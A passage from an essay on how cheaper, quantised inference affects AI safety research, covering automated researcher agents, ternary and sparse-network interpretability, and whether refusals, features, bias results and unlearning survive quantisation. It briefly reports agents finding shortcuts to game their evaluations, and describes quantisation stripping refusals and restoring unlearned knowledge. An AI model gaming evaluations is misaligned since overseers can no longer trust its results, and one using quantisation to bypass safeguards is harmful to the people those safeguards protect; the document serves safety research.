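The agents' work would cost about $1,400 per problem, which a human researcher would earn in a little over nine hours at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues pay. Five agents working for the full 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, would use $960 of inference. The 150 methods would add $450 if each needed an hour of chip time at $3 an hour, half for training and half for evaluation. The total leaves out the cost of the models that judged some of the answers.

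Halving the price of inference would therefore save $480 per problem, or about three hours of a researcher's pay. Anyone who can afford a researcher can already afford these agents. Larger projects cost more but are still affordable. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on a 72-billion-parameter model, using Petri to score all ten behaviours together. At $4 an hour each, the agents would have cost about $8,000, plus the chips and audits.

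An earlier project had a different balance of costs. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents that worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong one trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had closed 23% in seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents' 800 hours cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including chips as well as inference. If inference cost $4 an hour here too, which is a guess, it was less than a fifth of the total, and halving its price would pay for only about 10% more agent hours.

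These results have only partly carried over to frontier models. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Chen and colleagues did better with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. An agent built on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours and brought the Opus model to 65% on their alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The audit covered only the ten chosen behaviours, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

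This way of working can also be used for capabilities research. With different benchmarks, the same agents could try to make a model better at mathematics, and they would benefit equally from cheaper tokens. Capability researchers may even have the advantage, because they can easily check whether a program runs or an answer is correct. Chen and colleagues worry that the harder alignment failures will show up only when a model works independently for days. If so, each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes, and alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities.

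### What fits on one server

For researchers with small budgets, quantisation may matter more because it lets them run a model at all than because it lowers the price of a token. EleutherAI ran its timing tests on a quantised version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, using a single Nvidia RTX A6000. That card has 48 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 140 gigabytes the weights would take up at 16 bits. Writing one label took about three seconds, so writing a million would take 36 days, which is slow but feasible on one workstation.

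The next table gives the memory the weights need and the fewest 80-gigabyte cards that can hold them. The 4-bit figures include half a bit per weight for the scales.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Cards | Memory at 4 bits | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 4.5 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 39 GB | 1 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 228 GB | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 560 GB | 8 |

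Servers with eight such cards are a standard product, and a well-funded university department may own one or share a cluster of them. The 4-bit trillion-parameter model just fits on one server, with about 80 gigabytes left for attention caches and other data. The 16-bit version needs four servers connected by a fast network. At $3 per card an hour, one server rents for about $4,000 a week and four for about $16,000. A ternary version would fit on three cards, which would let many more groups run a model of this size.

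Running a model locally also gives researchers access that companies don't sell. Paulo and colleagues note that the cheaper form of simulation needs the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which the providers of the best closed models don't reveal. Without them, a researcher has to use a version that costs about five times as much. Interpretability research also requires reading or changing a model's activations, and no ordinary paid service lets customers do that with a closed model. For an academic group, the main benefit of quantisation may be the ability to examine and experiment on the internals of a large model.

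EleutherAI found that giving the labelling model more information made its explanations vaguer, and suspected that quantisation and the model's size might be the cause. If researchers study a quantised model itself, their findings may also not hold for the original.

### Work that needs gradients or exact weights

Quantisation helps much less with training. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because it stores a gradient, a high-precision copy and two running averages as well as the weight itself. For a trillion weights, that comes to 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 of the 80-gigabyte cards. A safety researcher therefore can't use one server to study how full training changes a model of this size.

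A cheaper alternative is to freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The frozen weights can be stored in 4 bits, since training doesn't change them. Chen and colleagues' agents used an adapter in one of the best methods they found, which was for reducing deception. But training an adapter still takes more memory than inference, because the gradients have to pass through the whole model and the chips have to store many intermediate values for this.

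Training the sparse autoencoders also takes a lot of compute. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 14 Nvidia H20-3e chips to train them for three Qwen3 models. The autoencoders covered every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, but only some layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. An autoencoder learns to reproduce a model's activations, so one trained on a quantised model is also trained on whatever errors the rounding introduced.

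Some interpretability methods use hardly any inference. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) work out directly from the weights of the model and the autoencoder which tokens a feature responds to or promotes. They needed a language model only to check the method, and its judgements agreed well with theirs. Cheaper tokens wouldn't make this analysis noticeably cheaper, and rounded weights might change its results. Only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models they studied were clearly tied to a group of related tokens. The test is narrow, but it suggests that many features do something a label based on example passages would miss.

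### What holds safety research back

Cheaper inference can speed up safety research only to the extent that inference costs limit it. Wen et al. describe human researchers as the bottleneck, because there are more promising directions than people to pursue them. Most of the team works at Anthropic, which has far more computing power than a university, so this may be less true elsewhere. The incomplete coverage of an 8-billion-parameter model by He et al. suggests that some groups still run short of chips, although that group needed them for training autoencoders rather than for inference.

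Safety research also depends on access to models, which cheaper inference doesn't provide. Outsiders couldn't have repeated the experiment on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 at any price, because Anthropic hasn't released it.

Ideas seem to be plentiful for problems with a clear score. Chen and colleagues found that agents given human ideas to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Good tests are scarcer. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can't game. Their own agents found shortcuts in the data, such as noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem is often correct.

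All this evidence comes from a few projects, mostly at one company. A survey of safety teams, or a lab's safety budget broken down into chips and salaries, would be much better evidence. Until then, we can use the speed-up formula to see how sensitive the answer is to inference's share of a project's costs.

Suppose a researcher spends $23,500 on inference to label a million features, and 500 hours at $150 an hour preparing the work and interpreting the results. The labour costs $75,000, so inference is only 24% of the total. The table compares this with three other projects. The shares in the first and last rows are invented, and the share in the second row comes from the estimate of $1,400 per problem for Chen and colleagues' agents.

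| Project | Inference share of cost | Gain if inference costs half as much | Gain if inference is 1.3 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling run, computing only | 90% | 1.82 times | 1.26 times |
| Automated researchers, without human labour | 68% | 1.52 times | 1.19 times |
| Labelling run with 500 hours of human work | 24% | 1.14 times | 1.06 times |
| Mostly human thought | 5% | 1.03 times | 1.01 times |

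Halving the cost of inference doesn't double how much researchers get done. Even the labelling run in the first row gains only 82%, and that falls to 14% when the researcher's time is included. Automated researchers could raise inference's share of the cost by taking over some of the human work, but somebody would still have to decide whether to believe their results.

Checking the work may be the hardest part to make cheaper. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. A developer might then become confident that a model is safe when it isn't. If tokens cost half as much, agents could produce twice as many safety arguments for the same money, but a person would need just as long to check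 each one.

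## Test whether low-bit networks are easier to understand

A network that people could read directly would reduce the human checking that slows safety research. Am8ryllis hoped that ternary weights would produce such a network, and the extra risk is worth taking only if that is at least plausible.

### Why three values might help

The five weights rounded earlier, 0.42, -0.13, 0.07, -0.70 and 0.02, became 1, 0, 0, -1 and 0 in ternary form. With the original weights, the network multiplies each input by a different decimal and adds the results. With the ternary weights, it subtracts the fourth input from the first and multiplies the result by a shared scale. The other three connections can be removed because their weights are 0.

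Ternary networks also seem to tolerate losing connections. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) forced two weights in every group of four to zero, which raised its measure of damage by 18.8% for a 16-bit model but only 5.7% for a ternary one.

Some LessWrong commenters had similar hopes after researchers announced the ternary method BitNet b1.58 in 2024. One thought -1s, 0s and 1s would be easier to interpret than decimals, though "not a silver bullet". Another suggested that if a unit in the network serves several purposes, a decimal weight can be a compromise between them, whereas a ternary weight can only push up, push down or do nothing. The commenter expected this to make the network reorganise so that purposes overlapped less.

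However, a "ternary" model can have more than three distinct weight values. *Scaling Post-Training Ternarisation to Qwen3-8B* (2026) describes a rounded model that uses about 1.64 bits per weight, but different groups of weights have different scales and offsets, so the restored weights can take many values. BitNet comes closer to having only three values because it uses a single scale for a whole matrix of weights.

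A more basic difficulty is that "the first input minus the fourth" means little to a reader who doesn't know what those inputs represent. Automated solvers don't solve this, because someone still has to decide what to ask them. The circuits would also be enormous. If 99% of the weights in a trillion-parameter ternary model were zero, 10 billion connections would remain. Adding up two-valued inputs takes roughly five logic gates per connection, or about 50 billion gates before simplification. Am8ryllis's fallback was graph-layout software, which can handle only hundreds of millions of connections.

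### How many more weights it would need

The main complaint in the replies to *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability* was that coarser weights would mean a much larger network. Am8ryllis asked whether matching Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, would take more than 140 billion ternary weights. Storing as many bits as Chinchilla's 16-bit weights would take about 700 billion, but a model may not need all those bits. Another commenter guessed that the network might need at least 10,000 times as many weights, but liked the idea because each weight in a very wide network with only a small part active at a time would do fewer things and be easier to label.

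Am8ryllis replied that the number of weights was the wrong measure, because a larger network might still end up with fewer gates. Most of its weights would be zero, and simplifying the logic would remove more.

The evidence since then makes 10,000 look far too high, at least for small models. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) describes a BitNet model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, as competitive with full-precision models. Ouyang and colleagues found that ternary models fell behind with longer training, but by far less than 10,000-fold. A participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that training at about 4 bits per weight had already matched 32-bit training, so a good result at 1.6 bits wasn't very surprising.

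But BitNet restricts only the weights to so few values. Am8ryllis also wanted two-valued activations, weights that are mostly zero and a recurrent design, and each of these could increase the number of units needed. *Hadamrnn* notes that simple RNNs are highly sensitive to changes in their recurrent weights, and that no earlier method had successfully made those weights binary or ternary.

Some weights may also need high precision. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) rounds the weights of an already trained model but keeps a small fraction of important ones at 16 bits. In the 2-bit setting, keeping those weights at 16 bits nearly doubled scores on a set of school mathematics problems. A model trained with ternary weights might not need such precise weights, but perhaps only because it uses several connections in place of one.

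### Three features in two dimensions

The other complaint was about superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) describes it as a form of compression that works because only a few features are present at any one time. Superposition makes networks hard to read because one neuron takes part in several unrelated features.

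Suppose a network has two units and needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction, spaced evenly around a circle:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (-0.5, 0.87)
- C = (-0.5, -0.87)

When a feature is present, the network adds its direction to the state of the two units. To read a feature back, it multiplies the state by that feature's direction, number by number, adds the results and sets any negative total to zero. If only A is present, the state is (1, 0). The totals are 1 for A and -0.5 for B and C, so the final readings are 1 for A and zero for the other two. If A and B are both present, they partly cancel, and the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1.

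Rounding these directions to ternary values by BitNet's rule gives A = (1, 0), B = (-1, 1) and C = (-1, -1). The readings in the next table are scaled so that a feature on its own gives 1.

| Features present | Exact directions: A, B, C | Ternary directions: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 |
| B and C | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1, 1 |

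The ternary network still has superposition, but the interference is now uneven. B and C no longer interfere with each other, but A disappears whenever B or C is present. If each unit's state could also take only two values, the network would have only four possible states for eight combinations of features, so some combinations would be indistinguishable.

Am8ryllis answered that a network can still fit more than *n* features into *n* bits if few of them occur together, and didn't see why coarse values would greatly reduce the number that fit. The arithmetic mostly supports this for wide networks. In a layer of 1,000 units, two random directions made of 1s and -1s typically overlap by about 0.03, the same as two random directions with decimal values. If nine such features are present and the network then rounds every unit's state to 1 or -1, the overlap between each feature and the state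 falls from 0.33 to about 0.27, which is still far above the 0.03 typical of random directions.

The same arithmetic makes it less likely that ternary weights would separate the features. If coarse values leave plenty of room for superposition, there is little pressure during training to avoid it. Coarse values may also make the overlap harder to analyse. The critic argued that interference stops people from adding features together sensibly or splitting a state back into its features. Sparse autoencoders depend on both operations, and rounding the state after each sum makes the sum less accurate.

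Am8ryllis would have welcomed a ternary network without superposition, even a larger one, and planned to try other techniques if superposition remained. That is reasonable, but in that case the interpretability would have to come from the other techniques.

### Li's experiment with modular addition

The most direct test is in a workshop paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (Li, 2024). Li suspected that networks with discrete weights might learn discrete algorithms that are easier for people to follow, and looked for them using a task that has a simple discrete solution.

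The task was addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which wraps round to 37. Earlier researchers had worked out how a small full-precision transformer does this. It turns each number into an angle, so that 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn and 50 becomes 50/113. Adding the angles gives one full turn plus 37/113, and the full turn makes no difference. The network then checks every possible answer *c* by rotating back by the angle for *c*, which in effect gives it a score of

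cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The score is highest when *c* is the right answer. The frequency *k* sets how many times the angle goes round as the input runs from 0 to 113. The network uses several frequencies because with *k* = 1 alone, 36 and 38 would score almost as well as 37.

Li trained a transformer with the same dimensions: one layer, four attention heads, 128 numbers to represent each token and 512 neurons. The main version had binary weights of -1 and 1, and another had ternary weights. Li trained both for 10,000 passes through the data, using BitNet's form of quantisation-aware training.

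To identify the algorithm, Li broke down the numbers inside each network into waves of different frequencies. A network that uses angles should have a few strong frequencies. Both low-bit networks had them, in the vectors that represent the input numbers and in the scores for the answers. Li also measured how much of each neuron's activity was explained by simple products of waves at a single frequency, such as cos(a) × cos(b). A network needs these products to add angles, and they explained noticeably less of the activity in the binary network than in the full-precision one.

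All three kinds of network therefore seem to have learned similar algorithms based on waves. The low-bit networks had more noise, so they were harder to interpret with the same methods. The ternary network fell between the other two. The low-bit networks also showed grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only later starts getting new ones right. The binary networks usually grokked in fewer passes through the training data than full-precision networks.

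Li acknowledges not having identified the exact algorithm. Full-precision networks can solve the task in at least two ways, known as the clock and the pizza, and can use several at once. Li also left the first and last layers at full precision, because training failed otherwise. This weakens the result as a test of Am8ryllis's plan, since the first layer turns numbers into angles, which is easy with precise weights. The set-up also didn't limit activations to two values or push most weights to zero.

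This toy task counts against the general claim that coarse weights alone will push a network towards simple discrete logic, but it can't show what happens in a language model. Modular addition needs only a few frequencies, and 512 neurons leave plenty of room for them, so the network has little need for superposition, which makes language models so hard to interpret. Waves may also just be the easiest solution for gradient descent to find in this problem.

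No published study seems to have reverse-engineered a language model trained with ternary weights and compared it with a matched full-precision one. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) examined neurons in several language models, but these were ordinary models whose weights were rounded to 4 or 8 bits after training.

### Fewer connections instead of coarser ones

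In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers tested very sparse connections without restricting the remaining weights to a few values. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a set level. What remains is called a circuit. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections, and people can follow every one. One unit detects the opening quotation mark, a second records its type, and an attention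 head copies the type to the end of the string.

Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict the model's mistakes. One circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the text so far, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause errors. It did, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

These results expose a gap in one of Li's arguments. Li thought low-bit networks were unlikely to learn better algorithms, because a full-precision network can copy any low-bit network by using the same weights. But a dense transformer can also copy any sparse one, and in practice it learns much more tangled circuits. So restricting a network during training can change which solution it finds, even though the restriction adds no new abilities. Reducing the number of connections evidently has this effect, but it is still an open question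 whether reducing the number of values each weight can take does too.

Overlapping weights may explain the difference. Even if researchers knew all of a model's features, the weights between those features would still overlap. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, explains that this can create "interference weights", strong apparent links between features that never interact. Deleting most of the connections removes these links, but rounding the weights to -1 or 1 does not.

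Single weights are also easier to explain in sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when a given weight matters. They switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied, and checked whether this preserved the network's performance on new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short explanation.

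OpenAI's researchers also tried forcing the features in their circuits to take only two values, as Am8ryllis's design requires. This often worked, but some features carried more information than two values can represent. One had three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Features became easier to reduce to two values when the researchers allowed more nonzero weights, which made the circuits larger. The two simplifications that Am8ryllis wanted to combine may therefore conflict.

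Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, for both training and inference, because chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and scattered weights make that difficult. OpenAI's researchers also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to build frontier models this way, but they hope to build a fully understood model at about the level of GPT-3.

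Restricting activity may hurt performance less than restricting weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block fire for any token. Descriptions of its neurons predicted with 87% accuracy when they would fire, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons, so the result gives some support to the commenter who wanted a very wide network with little of it active. In an ordinary dense block trained to imitate the sparse one, each neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

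Special training may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the computations of existing language models can be described about as sparsely using their ordinary neurons as using sparse autoencoders.

So better interpretability doesn't have to come with cheaper inference. The clearest gains so far come from models that are far too expensive for anyone to want as a product, so they do little to speed up capabilities. Researchers could also pursue the sparsity in Am8ryllis's plan without the low-bit weights, which seems likely to keep most of the benefit to understanding and avoid most of the risk that the objection describes.

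### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would train four language models on the same text:

| | Dense connections | Sparse connections |
|---|---|---|
| **16-bit weights** | ordinary model | effect of sparsity alone |
| **Ternary weights** | effect of coarse values alone | close to Am8ryllis's plan |

The models should predict text equally well, which means making some of them wider. Otherwise a model might have simpler circuits only because it has learned less. Each version needs several long training runs, because short runs make ternary weights look better than they are. A few tens of millions of nonzero weights would be enough to start with, and that is about the largest size weight-sparse training has reached. A fifth model with two-valued activations, if it could be trained at all, would test the logic-gate idea directly.

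For each model, researchers would extract circuits for the same tasks and count the connections needed to reach the same accuracy. They would also measure faithfulness, or how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues divide the probability that the circuit gives to the model's answer by the probability that the full model gives it. For a prompt about a hungry boy looking for something to do, their full model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. An 11-neuron circuit kept 95% of that probability. The rest of the model, without those neurons, kept only 20%, so the prediction depended mostly on the circuit.

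These two scores aren't enough, because a small circuit can get the right answers in a different way from the full model. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of OpenAI's work, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits but found serious problems with the method for extracting them. In one check, the task was to follow male names with "is" and female names with "when", a rule that makes no sense in English. The extraction method still found a circuit of about 30 units that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 units.

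In another check, circuits had to predict the pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. The method used only sentences with one man and one woman to find the circuits, and it often produced ones that failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of the same-gender sentences right.

The experiment should therefore include a nonsense task as a control and test every circuit on kinds of prompt that weren't used to extract it. A commenter on the replication also suggested removing random or deliberately awkward sets of the supposedly irrelevant units instead of removing them all at once, because when they are all removed together, the method can pick units whose effects happen to cancel out.

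If the dense ternary model had much smaller circuits than the ordinary one, and those circuits passed these checks, that would support Am8ryllis's claim and turn the objection into a trade-off. If only the two sparse models had small circuits, researchers could get the same understanding from sparse 16-bit weights, and there would be no interpretability case for ternary weights.

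## Check that safety findings carry over to the quantised model

Even a circuit that passes every check describes only the network it came from. Quantisation creates a second network with slightly different weights, and people often study one version and use the other. An academic group may study a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model because it fits on one server, then draw conclusions about the 16-bit original. A company may test the original for dangerous behaviour, then sell access to a 4-bit copy. Both need evidence that their findings hold for the other version.

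An advantage of Am8ryllis's plan is that researchers would study the same version that customers use, because nobody would run a separate 16-bit version of a network trained with ternary weights. But if companies kept selling ordinary transformers, findings about the ternary network would still have to carry over to them.

### One autoencoder, two sets of weights

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether a model's features survive quantisation. Duan used, unchanged, sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan then ran the same text through the original and quantised versions of each model (200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma) and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token.

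The next step was to calculate the correlation between a feature's responses in the two versions, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. Suppose a feature's responses to five tokens are 0, 0, 4, 0 and 2 in the original. If they are 0, 1, 3, 0 and 2 in the quantised version, the correlation is 0.94. If they are 0, 2, 3, 0 and 1, it falls to 0.73, because the feature now responds more to the second token than to the fifth.

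Duan counted a feature as surviving if its correlation was above 0.9, damaged if it was below 0.5, and degraded in between. At a correlation of 0.9, the original responses account for 81% of the variation in the quantised ones. The 0.9 threshold is a convention, and moving it changes the results a lot. At 6 bits, 80% of Pythia's active features survive with a threshold of 0.8, 62% with 0.9, and 44% with 0.95.

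Duan also measured perplexity, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table covers the 7,144 Gemma features that responded to more than one token in a thousand.

| Bits per weight | Survived | Degraded | Damaged | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
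| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Someone choosing a bit width by perplexity alone would prefer 7 bits to 8, even though nearly a fifth of the features degraded at 7 bits. The apparent improvement may come from the test rather than the model. The unquantised Gemma had a perplexity of 459 when Duan cut the text into separate chunks of 256 tokens, and 46 when the chunks were longer and overlapped. The 6-bit version's perplexity got 4.0% worse with the short chunks but seemed to improve by 3.5% with the longer ones. If the way the text is cut up can reverse the result, small changes in perplexity are a poor guide to whether two versions are alike.

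The 4-bit figure is less informative than it seems because a company would probably reject both 4-bit models before examining their features. Duan used simple rounding with a single scale for each row of weights, which handles outliers badly. This made the 4-bit Gemma visibly worse at predicting text and multiplied Pythia's perplexity by nearly five. Better methods do less harm at 4 bits and may preserve more features, but Duan didn't test them. The 6- and 7-bit results are more worrying because those versions would have passed an ordinary quality check.

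The damage was fairly predictable from how strongly each feature responded at its peak in the original model. At 6 bits, 92% of the Gemma features in the top quarter by peak response survived, compared with only 5% in the bottom quarter. Researchers can therefore tell from the original model which findings are most at risk. A safety-relevant feature that never responds strongly would be a bad one to rely on in a quantised model.

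Correlation can also mislead. If every response of a feature halved, its correlation would still be 1, but a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed level might stop working. A feature might also survive in a slightly different form that the old autoencoder detects poorly but a new one would find. Duan also didn't switch any features off to see whether they still had the same effect on the model's output.

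### Why two earlier studies look more reassuring

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that autoencoders trained on an original model worked nearly as well on the compressed version as autoencoders trained on that version. But they compressed GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B by pruning, which deleted half the weights in the main parts of each model, and didn't test quantisation.

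Many of their scores measure how well the autoencoder as a whole rebuilds the model's activations, and it can do this well even if individual features have changed. If a feature for French slang starts responding to formal French as well, the rebuilt activations may be almost as accurate as before, but the feature's label will be wrong.

The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement, because Duan also pruned Gemma-2-2B. Removing only the smallest 16% of the weights left 38.6% of the features above the 0.9 threshold, a much worse result than Gupte and colleagues reported after removing half. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Gupte and colleagues' pruning method also considers how active each weight's input usually is, which may preserve features better.

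The other reassuring study, by Singh and Sajjad, did use quantisation. They found hardly any change in the number of dead neurons, which stay near zero whatever the input. In the first layer of one model, OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also changed little overall. But the number of neurons that contributed strongly to Mistral-7B's answers fell from 1,487 to 1,113 at 4 bits, and the 8-bit version of Phi-2 lost 17 points of accuracy on film reviews.

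Singh and Sajjad used more careful 4- and 8-bit methods than Duan did, which should cause less damage. But they mostly counted neurons and averaged scores, which can hide changes in individual neurons. Two versions of a model could each have 23% dead neurons, but not the same ones. Measuring how well each feature correlates between the original model and a well-made 4-bit version would show whether the methods or the measures explain the different results. This would take little more than an autoencoder and both sets of weights.

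### Refusals can disappear while quality holds

A company may care less about features than about whether the quantised model still refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantised versions of six models, none larger than about 7 billion parameters, with the most precise version available of each. In nine cases, the refusal rate fell by at least ten points while the main quality score rose or fell by no more than two. A tenth case narrowly missed the quality cut-off.

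Seven of the nine came from the 11 versions made at 4 bits with GPTQ or a rival method, AWQ. These are the four made with GPTQ:

| Model | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A developer who ran quality tests first, and safety tests only on versions that looked suspicious, could have released all four. To check the language model's judgements of the answers, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 of them. About 90% of the new labels matched the originals, and none of the ten cases changed category.

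The pattern did not appear in any of the 22 versions that used 4 to 8 bits in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers, although one 4-bit version failed Kadadekar's wider checks. So bit width alone does not determine whether a version is safe. The label can also understate the number of bits used. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, found that a nominally 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B used 5.2 bits per weight, because such files keep some parts of the model at higher precision.

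Refusals also held up much better in Ferrara's tests of that model, which refused about 98% of directly harmful requests at every width tested, from 16 bits down to about 1.1. The model is larger and newer than any of Kadadekar's, and Ferrara used different quantised files, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Given both results, it would be unwise to assume either that a frontier model would lose refusals as a small Llama does or that it wouldn't.

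Quantising the attention cache, as well as the weights, can make a model less safe, and larger models aren't automatically protected. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts, with the attention cache stored in fewer bits. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals although its perplexity rose by only 3%. The bit width at which refusals began to collapse varied by four bits between model families, and no width was safe for all of them.

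Looking inside the model may not reveal the problem either. Kadadekar measured the refusal direction, a pattern of activity associated with refusing, in the GPTQ and AWQ versions. Its similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every version, including those that had mostly stopped refusing. Duan's models kept their perplexity even though their features changed, so tests of a model's internals and tests of its outputs can't replace each other.

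### Answers that change in both directions

Tests for social bias have produced conflicting results, partly because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 10 models with 50 quantised versions of them, using 5.1 million responses and 13 sets of questions. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score did not change significantly. Where overall scores did change, they improved about as often as they got worse.

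Suppose a model gives 100 biased answers to 1,000 questions. After quantisation, 50 of those answers become unbiased and 50 previously unbiased answers become biased. The total is still 100, but 100 answers have changed. If the new biased answers mostly concern one group of people, that group is worse off. Hua and colleagues found that bias against some groups rose by up to 18.6% while bias against others fell by up to 14.1%.

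Answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to change if the model had been uncertain. Small shifts in the probabilities from rounding would explain this. A three-point shift reverses a choice between answers at 51% and 49%, but not one between 95% and 5%. Ferrara offers a similar explanation for why refusals survived in Qwen3.6-27B. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, so those decisions may rarely be close. The 4-bit versions Hua and colleagues tested changed 4 to 6 times as many answers as the 8-bit ones, and larger models were not consistently more stable.

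Ferrara also tested open-ended answers, using 320 requests in eight languages. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, Qwen3.6-27B avoided biased answers about 97% of the time in a multiple-choice test, but roughly a quarter of its open-ended answers contained a stereotype. According to an independent judge model, the share was 23.8% at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit.

Ferrara gives no 16-bit result for this test, so these numbers don't show that quantisation caused the stereotypes. A second judge, from the same family as the model, found far fewer stereotypes, but its figure rose steadily with compression, from 4.2% to 7.8%. Ferrara calls the increase provisional. Stronger support comes from a different test with about 960 answers per version, in which the independent judge's figure rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits. The safer conclusion is that multiple-choice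 tests can miss bias that appears when a model writes freely, whatever its bit width.

### Knowledge that comes back

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a finished model through further training, called unlearning, that is meant to preserve its other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that quantising such a model could restore part or even most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

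Later work has found the same effect. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), models that had unlearned a set of news articles kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of them at full precision, and about 54% after 4-bit quantisation.

Rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning often changes the weights only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.41 and the scale is 0.1, both values round to 0.4, and the change disappears. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that even strong unlearning changes a typical weight in Llama-3.1-8B by around a millionth, while neighbouring 4-bit values are about 840 millionths apart. Only about one weight in 840 would then round to a different value, and the model would recover almost everything it had unlearned. When a model recovers only part of it, the unlearning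 method presumably made larger changes or concentrated them in fewer weights.

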